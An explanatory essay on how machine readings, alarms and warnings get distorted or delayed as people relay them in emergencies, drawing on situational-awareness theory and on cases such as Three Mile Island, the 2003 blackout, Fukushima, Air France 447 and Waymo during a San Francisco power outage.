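# How machine reports are distorted when people relay them in a crisis

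## Situational awareness and the chain of reports

In an emergency at a chemical plant, on a railway or in a fleet of driverless cars, much of what people know about the event starts with a machine. A gauge, a smoke detector or an onboard computer registers a change, and someone near the equipment reads the result and passes it on. The people with the authority to evacuate a district or halt a fleet usually work elsewhere, so they act on what others tell them the machine showed.

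A machine report is anything a machine produces about its own state or surroundings, such as a light, a reading, an alarm, a log, a video or a written summary. The operator is the person who watches or controls the machine directly. A relay is a person or system that passes on a report it did not originate, and a hop is one transfer of a report from one holder to the next. Good reporting should give the final recipients situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

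### Three levels of awareness

The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment). She gave her definition in 1988 and published the full model in 1995. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, still starts from her model, which has three levels. Level 1 is perception, noticing the relevant things in the surroundings. Level 2 is comprehension, working out what they mean. Level 3 is projection, judging what they will do in the near future.

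Someone heating a pan of milk sees the surface start to rise (perception), realises that the milk is coming to the boil (comprehension) and expects it to boil over within seconds (projection). If that person is in the next room and a child at the cooker calls out "there are bubbles", the child has passed on a perception, and the listener has to work out what it means and what will happen next. If the child calls out "it's fine" instead, the listener gets a judgement without the observation behind it and has no way to check it.

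Situational awareness seems to matter for performance, though the link is loose. The National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, several of them in military aviation. That figure includes only positive findings. Stanton, Salmon and Walker point out in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* (2017) that people sometimes perform well with poor awareness and badly with good awareness.

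### Awareness in a team

Endsley's model extends to groups through the concepts of team awareness and shared awareness. Team awareness is the extent to which each member knows what they need to know for their own job. Shared awareness is the extent to which members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. For example, a control-room operator needs a tank's pressure to one decimal place and a fire crew needs to know which road to avoid, but both need to know that the tank may vent. The National Academies conclude that it does no good for some members to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not.

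A person's place in an organization affects how closely their understanding of a situation matches that of others, and being closer to the center does not always help. Saner and colleagues (2009) found that shared awareness in a military command structure with a central team as its hub was better the further people were from the hub. Sending everyone the same message does not guarantee shared awareness either. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, stress that two people can receive identical battlefield information and draw contradictory conclusions from it.

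The British ergonomist Neville Stanton and his co-workers treat situation awareness as belonging to the whole system of people and devices, instead of to one person. On this "distributed" view, each person or device holds a different part of the awareness, and the parts need to be compatible but not identical. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart et al., 2006) illustrates the idea with a chemical leak. A handheld gas analyser senses the gas, compares the level with a threshold and indicates a hazard. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter and decides to get out. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and switches to a defensive response without ever seeing the reading.

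Endsley does not accept that awareness is a property of the system. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she reviews the criticisms of her model and the newer alternatives to it, and concludes that the criticisms rest on misreadings. She argues that a display or a log is a source of awareness but has none of its own. She also objects that if the system could have awareness, it would be enough for the information to be somewhere in the system, whether or not the person deciding knows it.

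The disagreement is partly about what "awareness" means. Stanton and colleagues credit the gas analyser with awareness "at least in the sense" that it holds relevant information, which is much less than Endsley means by the term. Their theory also answers her objection, because it treats incompatible views among the parts of a system as a danger in itself. The later review concludes that no single model suits every problem, and that seems right here. To find where a report went wrong, an investigator has to look at every device and person that handled it, as the distributed view recommends. An investigator who considers only what people were thinking will tend to stop at whatever the operator missed. But Endsley's test is better for judging whether the report did its job, which depends on whether the person who has to decide now knows what is happening.

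AI systems that work alongside people have revived the argument. Humr and colleagues (2024) argue on conceptual grounds, without testing any system, that such systems cannot share awareness with people, partly because they cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise. That premise is open to dispute. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) raise a problem that does not depend on what a machine can be aware of. They argue that when an AI system makes and changes its own plans, people cannot secure alignment with it by agreeing on a single output, because the plan may have changed by the time anyone acts.

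### One reading passed down the chain

A report from a machine to a decision-maker typically takes this route:

physical event → sensor → software → display → operator → spoken or written relay → supervisor → decision-maker

Real chains skip stages, branch, or double back when someone rings the control room to ask again, but this invented case follows the full version. Tank 4 at a chemical plant normally runs at 6 bar. Its relief valve opens at 10 bar and releases toxic vapour. At 13:30 the cooling fails and the pressure starts to climb by 0.08 bar a minute. At that rate it reaches 8.4 bar at 14:00 and will open the valve at 14:20. The plant's emergency director, in an office across town, has to decide whether to send a crew down the road beside the tank.

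| Time | Holder | What the holder has | Actual pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Sensor | 8.4 bar, give or take 0.2 | 8.4 bar |
| 14:00 | Software | 8.2 bar, the average of the last five minutes | 8.4 bar |
| 14:00 | Display | "8.2 bar" | 8.4 bar |
| 14:00 | Operator | 8.2 bar, and a memory that it was 6 half an hour ago | 8.4 bar |
| 14:06 | Assistant, phoning the supervisor | "Tank 4 is at about eight" | 8.9 bar |
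| 14:11 | Supervisor, writing the log | "Tank 4 high but under the limit" | 9.3 bar |
| 14:15 | Emergency director | "Tank 4 is stable" | 9.6 bar |

Nobody in the table lies, and until the last line each entry is an acceptable paraphrase of the one above it. The director sends the crew, and the valve opens five minutes later.

The software makes the first change. When pressure rises steadily, its five-minute average equals its value two and a half minutes ago, so the figure is 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.2 bar too low. Averaging is useful because raw signals jitter, but it is still an *alteration*, meaning that the value leaving the software differs from the one that went in. The operator makes another alteration by rounding 8.2 to "about eight" for the assistant. A misheard tank number would be a much worse alteration.

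The display shows neither a margin of error nor a trend, although the software has all the readings needed to calculate the rate of rise. The operator partly corrects this *omission* by telling the assistant that the pressure is "up from six", but the assistant leaves that phrase out on the phone. A different operator might have made matters worse by trusting the screen without checking it (automation bias) or by having lost track of the tank while automation ran it (being out of the loop).

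*Loss of context*, which is easily confused with omission, occurs when a reading arrives but the receiver lacks the information needed to interpret it. "About eight" is useful to a supervisor who knows that the tank normally runs at 6 bar and vents at 10, and that the reading dates from 14:00. The supervisor in this case knows only the limit, and so compares the reading with it and writes "under the limit", which would be equally true of a tank at rest.

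There is also a *delay* of fifteen minutes between the sensor and the director, during which the pressure rises by 1.2 bar. The delay would have done little harm on its own. If the director had received "8.4 bar at 14:00, rising 0.08 a minute", they could have worked out that the pressure was 9.6 bar at 14:15 and that five minutes remained. The old reading became dangerous because the people relaying it left out its time and rate of rise.

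In the last step, the supervisor changes "under the limit" to "stable". This is *added certainty*, because it turns a statement about one moment into a forecast. The director receives what Endsley calls a projection, though nobody along the chain made one. Organization theorists use the term "uncertainty absorption" for the wider habit of passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubt behind it.

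### Why a crisis strains the chain

On an ordinary day, people would catch most of these errors. The supervisor would know how the tank normally behaves, the assistant would have time to ask a second question, and someone could walk over and look at the gauge. An emergency removes these safeguards, often several at once.

The machine may be in a state that nobody on shift has seen before, which makes even an accurate reading hard to interpret. The equipment that would help explain the problem may also fail. Both happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. According to a review by Stanton and colleagues, the autopilot disconnected because the aircraft's systems lacked current airspeeds. The crew then did not know why it had disconnected or which control inputs would improve their situation. The missing sensor data had affected the pilots' understanding within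 two or three steps in the chain of reports, none of which involved a telephone.

In a crisis, more people also call the operator for readings. Each call takes time away from the screen, and people who call at different times get different numbers for the same tank. Many of the callers will not know one another. According to the National Academies, military teams formed at short notice have difficulty because their members are in different places, use different terminology, join and leave at different times, and have not worked together long enough to know what their colleagues can do. An emergency response drawn from several agencies has much the same make-up.

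Reports often end up at an emergency operations centre, a room where agencies coordinate their response away from the scene. *Correcting Blindness in the Nerve Center* (Russas, 2015), a thesis by an official of the Massachusetts Emergency Management Agency, describes how hard it is for people there to understand a complicated event remotely, under stress and short of time, and then share that understanding with everyone else. Its main example is Hurricane Katrina in 2005. It cites the Harvard researchers Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who blamed poor situational awareness for the slow response to the breach of the New Orleans levees and for officials' ignorance of conditions in the Superdome, where thousands had taken shelter. This explanation is partly circular, because not knowing the conditions in the Superdome is itself poor awareness. But it does show where the failure occurred, since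 the people inside the building knew the conditions and that knowledge did not reach the officials in usable form.

### What relays put right

Some relaying is necessary because a large plant has thousands of sensors, and a director who received all their output would know less about Tank 4. Somebody has to pick out the readings that matter and say what they mean. In the chemical leak described by Stanton and colleagues, the commander had no use for a gas concentration but needed the firefighter's judgement that the building was unsafe, which a pause in a doorway conveyed faster than a figure would have.

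People also notice gaps and fill them. Stanton and colleagues propose, as part of their theory, that one part of the system can compensate when another part's awareness degrades. They observed some of the ways this happens in a Royal Navy training simulator of a frigate's operations room. The crew sat side by side but talked mostly through headsets, over a common open line and as many as 40 point-to-point links. They pointed at the screen when something needed clearing up.

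*Role Playing Next Generation 9-1-1* (Grace, Tapia and colleagues, 2019) describes an exercise in which six staff at a US emergency call centre acted out calls of a kind they dealt with regularly. In the scene it analyses most closely, the call taker has to ask four times before the caller gives a usable address, and the caller then cannot say whether anyone is armed. The dispatcher and then the responders run into the same gap. Several of the staff look elsewhere for the missing information, an analyst finds it on social media, and the response resumes. This was role play with a few volunteers, set up to explore what such an analyst could contribute, so the analyst's success is weak evidence of how often real gaps get filled. The exercise is more informative about how staff notice a gap. Their protocol lists what a call taker must find out (where, what, weapons, who, when and why), which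 makes a missing answer about weapons hard to overlook.

The supervisor at the hypothetical plant had no such list. With a list that included "rising or falling?", the supervisor would have sent the assistant back to the operator, who knew the answer.

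## What a machine's report leaves out

Going back to the operator only helps if the operator's display is right. The display for Tank 4 was nearly right, but in four real accidents, a light, an alarm system, a gauge and a warning seriously misled the people in front of them before anyone relayed the information.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure. Seconds later the reactor shut down as designed, but its fuel kept giving off heat and still needed the cooling water.

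The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on a campaign group's website that draws on testimony to the official commission of inquiry, a light on the operators' panel showed whether the valve's opening mechanism had electric power. The power had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

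The power signal was a *command* to the valve, which can differ from the valve's *state*, open or closed. The two match as long as the valve works, so operators learn from everyday experience to treat one as the other. In this case the valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. Over a third of the reactor's coolant, about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres), escaped in the first 100 minutes through the valve and a drain line the operators were using.

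The operators had other evidence. The valve emptied into a pipe with a temperature sensor, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) in that pipe as the sign of an open valve. The temperature reached 285°F. But this valve or another had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe normally ran close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening at the start of the accident. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. Someone in another building then called to report more than six feet of water there, and the control-room computer gave the same figure. The operator who took the call did not know where the water was coming from and recommended stopping the sump pumps in case it was radioactive.

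Another instrument supported the wrong conclusion. The operators judged how much water was in the reactor by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was rising when the emergency pumps came on. They had been trained to keep the system from filling up completely, so they cut the emergency flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. About a minute later, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the reactor emptied, and the operators began draining water off.

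The fix for a command light is to measure the valve's actual state, for example with a switch that moves only when the valve moves, or a flow sensor in the pipe behind it. Each extra sensor needs wiring and maintenance, and can itself fail. A position switch may still indicate "closed" if the valve has moved but not sealed. The temperature sensor in the drain pipe already gave a rough measure of the valve's state, but it did not help because the plant had run with a leak for so long that a warning temperature looked normal.

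People also have to see the measurement. Lights on the panel showed that two valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed when they should have been open. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes, although the account concludes that this delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

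The operators could have stopped the leak without knowing the valve's position by shutting a backup valve in the same pipe. One procedure told them to do so once the pipe reached 130°F, but they were used to higher temperatures because of an older leak. They finally shut the backup valve at 6:22, and it is unclear who prompted them. The manufacturer's representative had asked about it in a conference call shortly after six. One operator testified at different times that an incoming supervisor had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to do.

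### Silent alarms in the blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. FirstEnergy, the electricity company at the centre of the failure, had lost its control-room alarms almost two hours earlier, and its operators assumed the lack of alarms meant nothing was wrong.

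Operators cannot watch every line and generator at once, so they rely on software to sound an alarm when something changes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation, describes how FirstEnergy's software failed. The alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data queued behind it until the program's memory buffers overflowed. It issued no further alarms.

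| Time | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives; the alarm program stalls soon after | Nobody |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line trips (disconnects itself) and reconnects | AEP, a neighbouring company, which rings FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails and a backup takes over | FirstEnergy's IT staff, through an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | The IT staff, through another automatic page |
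| 15:05 | A second high-voltage line trips after touching a tree | Nobody in FirstEnergy's control room |
| 15:08 | The IT staff finish restarting the main server; the alarm program stays frozen | Nobody: the IT staff believe they have fixed it |
| 15:42 | The IT staff learn that the alarms are not working | The IT staff and the operators |
| 16:06 | The loss of another major line sets off the collapse | Everyone |

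The rest of the computer system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the tripped lines by searching their own screens, but they did not know they needed to. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

The telephone calls should have revealed the failure. AEP could see from its own end of the first line that it had tripped, while FirstEnergy had no alarm and no log entry. AEP called three times in a little over an hour. The regional grid coordinator (MISO), another grid operator (PJM) and FirstEnergy's own field staff also called with information that contradicted what the control room believed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the operators used their outdated information to discount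 what the callers told them.

Doubting the first call was more reasonable than it looks. If a line trips on 1,000 of 10,000 imaginary afternoons and the alarm system is dead 1% of the time, the line trips without an alarm on 10 afternoons, while on 9,000 there is no alarm because the line hasn't tripped. If a neighbour rings after nine of the ten silent trips, and by mistake on 1% of the 9,000 quiet afternoons, or 90 times, then the chance of a real trip after one call is 9 in 99, or about 9%. A second call from an independent and equally reliable neighbour raises the chance to 90%, with 8.1 real trips against 0.9 mistakes. A line can only trip silently if the alarm system is dead, so the second call is also strong evidence that the alarms have failed. Three calls from AEP are weaker evidence than three from separate sources, but FirstEnergy had several separate sources.

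The servers had automatically paged the IT staff at each failure, and the staff went to work without alerting the control room. After the restart, their diagnostics showed every program running, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. When they learned at 15:42 that the alarms had failed, they and the operators discussed a more complete restart but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have disabled the functions that still worked.

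NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American body that sets reliability standards for the grid, objects to naming the failed alarm program as a cause. It attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organizations. There is evidence for that view, since FirstEnergy staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before, although not in this way, and the company had already decided to replace the system. But The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes software compiled from four million lines of code. No organization can expect to find every fault in a program of that size, but it can make sure that somebody notices when the program stops.

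Engineers can make a reporting system send a regular signal, for instance every minute, to show that it is working, so that a missing signal serves as an alarm. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no such function. When its servers failed, they alerted the IT staff but not the people who relied on the alarms.

A machine can also appear to be working because one part keeps running after another has failed. In FirstEnergy's control room, paper charts kept scrolling after the servers failed, but the pens drew a straight line at the last valid value. Investigators found no indication that any operator noticed. Similarly, the diagnostics at 15:08 confirmed that the alarm program was running but could not show whether it was producing alarms. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a recent case in which a network fault blocked data between two control centres while the secure link between them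 remained active.

A better test sends an artificial event through from the sensor and checks that it appears on the operator's screen. This test has drawbacks too. Operators have to look at test alarms all day and may start to ignore them or mistake a real event for a test. A test every five minutes can leave a failure hidden for almost five minutes. Operators who know that their alarms have failed still have to scan many screens by hand, which the investigators thought would make it hard to find the important one quickly.

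### The water gauges at Fukushima

The water-level gauges at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant would have passed a test of whether they were still responding. In March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami had cut off the plant's power, workers restored a gauge on Unit 1 at 21:30 on the first evening. According to TEPCO, the plant's owner, it showed the water 0.45 metres above the top of the fuel. The reading then rose, although nobody injected any water after the gauge was restored. TEPCO's later computer analysis implied that the water had dropped to the bottom of the fuel.

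The gauge did not measure the water level directly. It compared the pressure at the foot of two water-filled pipes. One pipe, the reference leg, normally stays full to a fixed height. The other, the variable leg, connects to a lower point on the reactor, so the pressure in it follows the level inside. The gauge works out the level from the difference:

displayed level = height of the reference leg − difference between the two water columns

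According to a document published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, the upper connection is slightly more than 5 metres above the top of the fuel. If the water in the reactor is 2 metres above the fuel, the water columns in the two legs differ by 3 metres and the gauge displays 5 − 3 = 2 metres. If 2 metres of water then boil away from the reference leg, the columns differ by only 1 metre and the gauge displays 4 metres, although the water level in the reactor has not changed. Water lost from the variable leg lowers the reading.

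TEPCO used this to explain the strange readings on Unit 1. By 00:30 on 12 March the gauge showed water 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel, and it stayed there until around 06:00. That roughly matches a reference leg that had lost much of its water and a variable leg that was still almost full. The reading then fell to 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel by about noon and stopped, which roughly matches a variable leg that had boiled dry as well. On the gauge, the water seemed to rise, hold steady, fall and hold steady again, but the changes were mostly in the gauge's own pipes. This is a reconstruction after the event, but it explains why the level seemed to rise with no water going in, which taking the reading at face value does not.

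A gauge of this type also cannot measure water levels below its lower connection. In another analysis, TEPCO describes a gauge that showed the water at a constant 3 metres below the top of the fuel from 04:00 to about 09:00, while the estimated level fell to near the bottom of the fuel. The reading stayed flat, like FirstEnergy's charts, although in this case the computer had not frozen.

The fix is to mark a reading as invalid when the instrument is outside the conditions it was built for. For this gauge, software could flag the level reading once the temperature around the pipes exceeded the boiling point of water at the current pressure. That requires a temperature sensor that survives the accident and an engineer who anticipated the problem. It also invalidates the only number people have, and in an emergency they may keep using it for lack of anything better.

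A warning about faulty readings has to be specific to be of much use. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 1 Parameters of Water level* (2011), a chart covering March to June, has a note that some indicators might not be working. The note is honest, but readers need to know which curve is doubtful and from what date to read the chart safely.

Restoring the gauges was harder than flagging them. TEPCO's *Operation of Filling Water to Reactor Water Level Gauge in Unit 2* (2011) reports that workers refilled the Unit 2 gauge's pipes in June 2011, but the surroundings were still hot enough to boil the water off again. They refilled the pipes in October, when the temperature inside the containment vessel had fallen to around 85°C.

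### The stall warning on Air France 447

The designers of the Airbus A330 included a rule for rejecting invalid data, and on Air France flight 447 that rule stopped a warning when the danger was greatest. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after the aircraft lost its airspeed readings. BEA (2012), the final report of the French air accident investigation bureau, attributes the lost readings to ice crystals that probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air.

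An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's stall warning depends on sensors that measure this angle, the angle of attack, and need enough airflow to work. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the software treats the angle as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers did this mainly to prevent false warnings.

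The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. From 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. At about 2:11:42, as the captain came back into the cockpit, the measured speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. By then the angle of attack was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

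From then on, the warning had the reverse of its apparent meaning:

| Pilot's action | Effect on the aircraft | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the nose (correct) | The angle falls and the measured speed becomes valid, but the aircraft is still stalled | Starts |
| Raises the nose (wrong) | The angle increases and the measured speed falls below 60 knots | Stops |

About fifteen seconds after the pilot announced that he had no more displays, he lowered the nose and the warning came back. BEA found that at least twice he seems to have responded to the returning warning by raising the nose, which silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after the captain returned, killing all 228 people on board.

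The cut-off probably made the captain's task harder, because he had missed the start of the emergency and the warning he heard kept starting and stopping. It did not cause the stall, since the crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of uninterrupted warning. A continuous warning probably would not have saved the aircraft after the captain came back either, because BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by then.

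The design was flawed because the warning was silent both when the aircraft was not stalled and when the system could not determine whether it was. One repair is to give the second condition its own signal. Another is to keep the warning on until a valid reading shows that the stall is over, though damaged sensors might then leave it sounding for the rest of the flight. BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds, and a study of whether cockpits should have an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly. Removing the 60-knot limit would bring back some of the false warnings it was meant to prevent. False warnings can also do harm, because crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as spurious.

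The flight director, a pair of guide bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer, had a related problem. The bars vanished when the computers lost valid speed readings and reappeared on their own when two readings matched again. BEA argued that this made the bars more believable, because a pilot who has seen bad guidance disappear will assume that whatever returns is good. At times, the returning bars indicated nose-up during the stall warning. BEA recommended reviewing whether pilots should have to switch the bars back on themselves.

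### Comparing instruments

A more general repair is to compare several instruments and look for disagreement, as the A330 already did. Its flight computers normally used the middle of three airspeeds, rejected any speed that strayed too far from the other two, and rejected all three if the remaining two disagreed. The comparison worked on flight 447, but the crew saw only its consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot, and no message showed that the computers had rejected the speeds. BEA recommended studying a dedicated warning for this. A warning might not have been enough, because one pilot worked out within eleven seconds that they had lost the speeds, and the crew still did not apply the procedure for that failure.

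Comparing instruments can also miss a fault that affects all of them at once. Suppose that each of three probes fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if one flight in 100,000 meets weather that blocks every probe, the true rate is ten thousand times higher than the calculated one. At Fukushima, TEPCO reports that a second channel on the Unit 1 gauge read about 0.8 metres lower than the first. That gap was a useful clue, but both channels depended on water-filled pipes in the same hot building. TEPCO thinks both pipes had probably lost all their water by noon, a fault that can make two gauges agree on a wrong figure.

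Instruments that work on different principles are less likely to fail together. When an aircraft's airspeed readings are unreliable, pilots can follow the emergency procedure and rely on the pitch of the nose and the engine thrust, which do not depend on the Pitot probes. But readings of different kinds take longer to reconcile. At Three Mile Island, a superintendent who arrived at about 4:45 a.m. saw that the pressurizer level was very high and the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen before and recognised as highly unusual. It still took the staff more than an hour and a half to shut the backup valve.

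Software can detect an error without identifying its source. On the day of the 2003 blackout, MISO had a state estimator, a program that compares measurements from across the grid with a model of which lines are connected. An analyst had switched off its automatic schedule to fix an earlier problem, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. When staff restarted the schedule at about 14:40, the program could not reach a solution because its model still included a line that had tripped at 14:02. It did not identify that line as the cause. At 15:09 an engineer pointed to the right line, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. Another twenty minutes passed before the operator rang PJM to check. The program was back on its normal schedule at 16:04, two minutes before the grid began to collapse.

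## Alarm floods and waiting reports

MISO's program came back too late for its results to be of much use. An accurate report can also be useless if it arrives among so many others that nobody notices it. Reports that arrive in large numbers tend to be read late as well, because they come in faster than people can read them.

### When alarms become a flood

In the simplest kind of alarm, software alerts the operator when one measurement crosses a preset limit. This works well for an isolated fault, but the parts of a plant depend on one another. If a pump stops, the flow downstream drops, the tank it fed runs low and whatever the flow was cooling heats up. Four alarms sound, all of them correct, but three are for consequences of the pump stopping.

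The number of alarms in a plant also tends to grow over the years. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, describes in *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* how designers add an alarm each time they realise something else could go wrong. Eventually, so many alarms sound in bad conditions that they overload the control room and cause failures themselves.

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two figures prevents a brief dip in the rate from ending one flood and starting another. The usual limits come from two documents, the EEMUA 191 guide, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the American standard ISA-18.2. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre,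 2021), guidance for chemical engineers, draws its definitions from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

Ten alarms in ten minutes, the flood limit, leaves an operator one minute for each alarm, which may be enough to read it but is seldom enough to deal with it. The same guidance sets a long-run target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console, on the assumption that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover. These limits are for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them.

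Many plants have far exceeded the limit. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended peak of 10 alarms in ten minutes with peaks of 180 in petrochemicals, 220 in oil and gas, and 350 in power generation, which is one alarm every 1.7 seconds. The comparison is fifteen years old, so it is a poor guide to how plants perform now.

### The alarm panel and printer at Three Mile Island

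More than 100 alarms went off within two minutes at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to Hanover College's *Three Mile Island*, a set of psychology lecture slides. An operator later told the official inquiry that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it gave the operators no useful information.

In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a full-scale model of the control room consoles from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes of the accident. The alarm lights were poorly organized and often hard to read, with no colour coding or order of priority. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels.

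Malone and colleagues blamed the crew's errors on the equipment, procedures and training rather than on deficiencies in the operators. Their inspection is good evidence that the panel was hard to use, but weaker evidence that a better panel would have prevented the errors, because the crew's training might have led them to cut the emergency water anyway.

The control room also had a printer that listed events in order. According to the Hanover College slides, it printed one item every four seconds, or 30 in two minutes. If 100 alarms arrived evenly over two minutes and each was one item, the last would print 4 minutes and 40 seconds late. Any new alarm would join the end of the queue, however serious it was.

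The real backlog grew much longer. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, put it at an hour in a statement for the accident's 40th anniversary. At four seconds an item, that is 900 items. NIRS also says that an operator deleted the waiting data to clear the backlog, losing almost all the data from a 90-minute period. A campaign group's account from four decades later is weak evidence for the exact length of the delay. But anyone with a slow printer does have to choose between a complete record that is an hour out of date and current information with a gap in the record.

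### Milford Haven

Fifteen years later, on 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists too many alarms as one reason the operators responded less effectively. It also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island.

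The summary also criticises the control-room screens for not giving the operators at Milford Haven an overview of the process. Without one, they would have found the flood of alarms harder to cope with. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators in a flood are likely to abandon the alarms and look for the cause by some other means. A good overview of the process is the obvious alternative.

HSE found that people at the refinery also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Operators do not always need to diagnose a fault before shutting down. A plant could treat a long alarm flood as reason enough to shut down, though a needless shutdown is expensive and can carry its own risks.

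### How long a report waits

Simple mathematics shows why delays get out of hand so quickly. Suppose that requests reach one worker at an average rate of L an hour and the worker can handle M an hour. As long as L is smaller than M, the mean time from a request's arrival to the end of its handling is:

mean time = 1 / (M − L)

To see why, call the mean time T and the average number of requests in hand N. A new request waits while those N are handled, and then it is handled itself. Each takes 1/M of an hour on average, so T = (N + 1)/M. The average number in hand also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each request stays, so N = L × T. Substituting this into the first equation gives T = 1/(M − L).

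For a worker who handles 60 requests an hour, the results are:

| Requests arriving per hour | Mean time until handled | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 29 |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 59 |
| 90 | No stable average | Grows by 30 an hour |

Going from 50 requests to 58 adds 16% to the work but makes the wait five times as long. If the requests were pressure readings from Tank 4, and the pressure was rising by 0.08 bar a minute, a reading that had waited 30 minutes would be 2.4 bar too low.

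The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that a single worker takes them in order, that nobody gives up waiting, and that handling times vary randomly, with many short and a few long. If every request took exactly one minute, the 30 minutes in the table would fall to 15.5. The arrival and handling rates must also stay the same long enough for the queue to settle, which would take days at 58 requests an hour. A larger team would have different waiting times, but its backlog would still grow if requests arrived faster than the team could handle them.

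According to the formula, the target of one alarm every ten minutes can work only if many alarms take less than ten minutes to handle, or if operators can deal with several at once. If each alarm took ten minutes and the operator handled them one at a time, L would equal M and the queue would never settle.

In an emergency, requests for help no longer arrive independently, because one event causes many people or machines to send them at once. The delay also outlasts the surge. If a worker who can handle 60 requests an hour receives 90 in one hour, 30 are left waiting. When arrivals drop back to 50 an hour, the worker can clear only 10 of the waiting requests each hour, so the backlog takes three hours to clear.

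### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so it stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes it first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker sends back advice but does not drive the car. The car stays where it is until the answer comes, so a late answer leaves it standing in the road.

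Waymo (2026) gives the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars met the first dark signals at around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and the remote staff fell behind. Cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

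Most crossings went well. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

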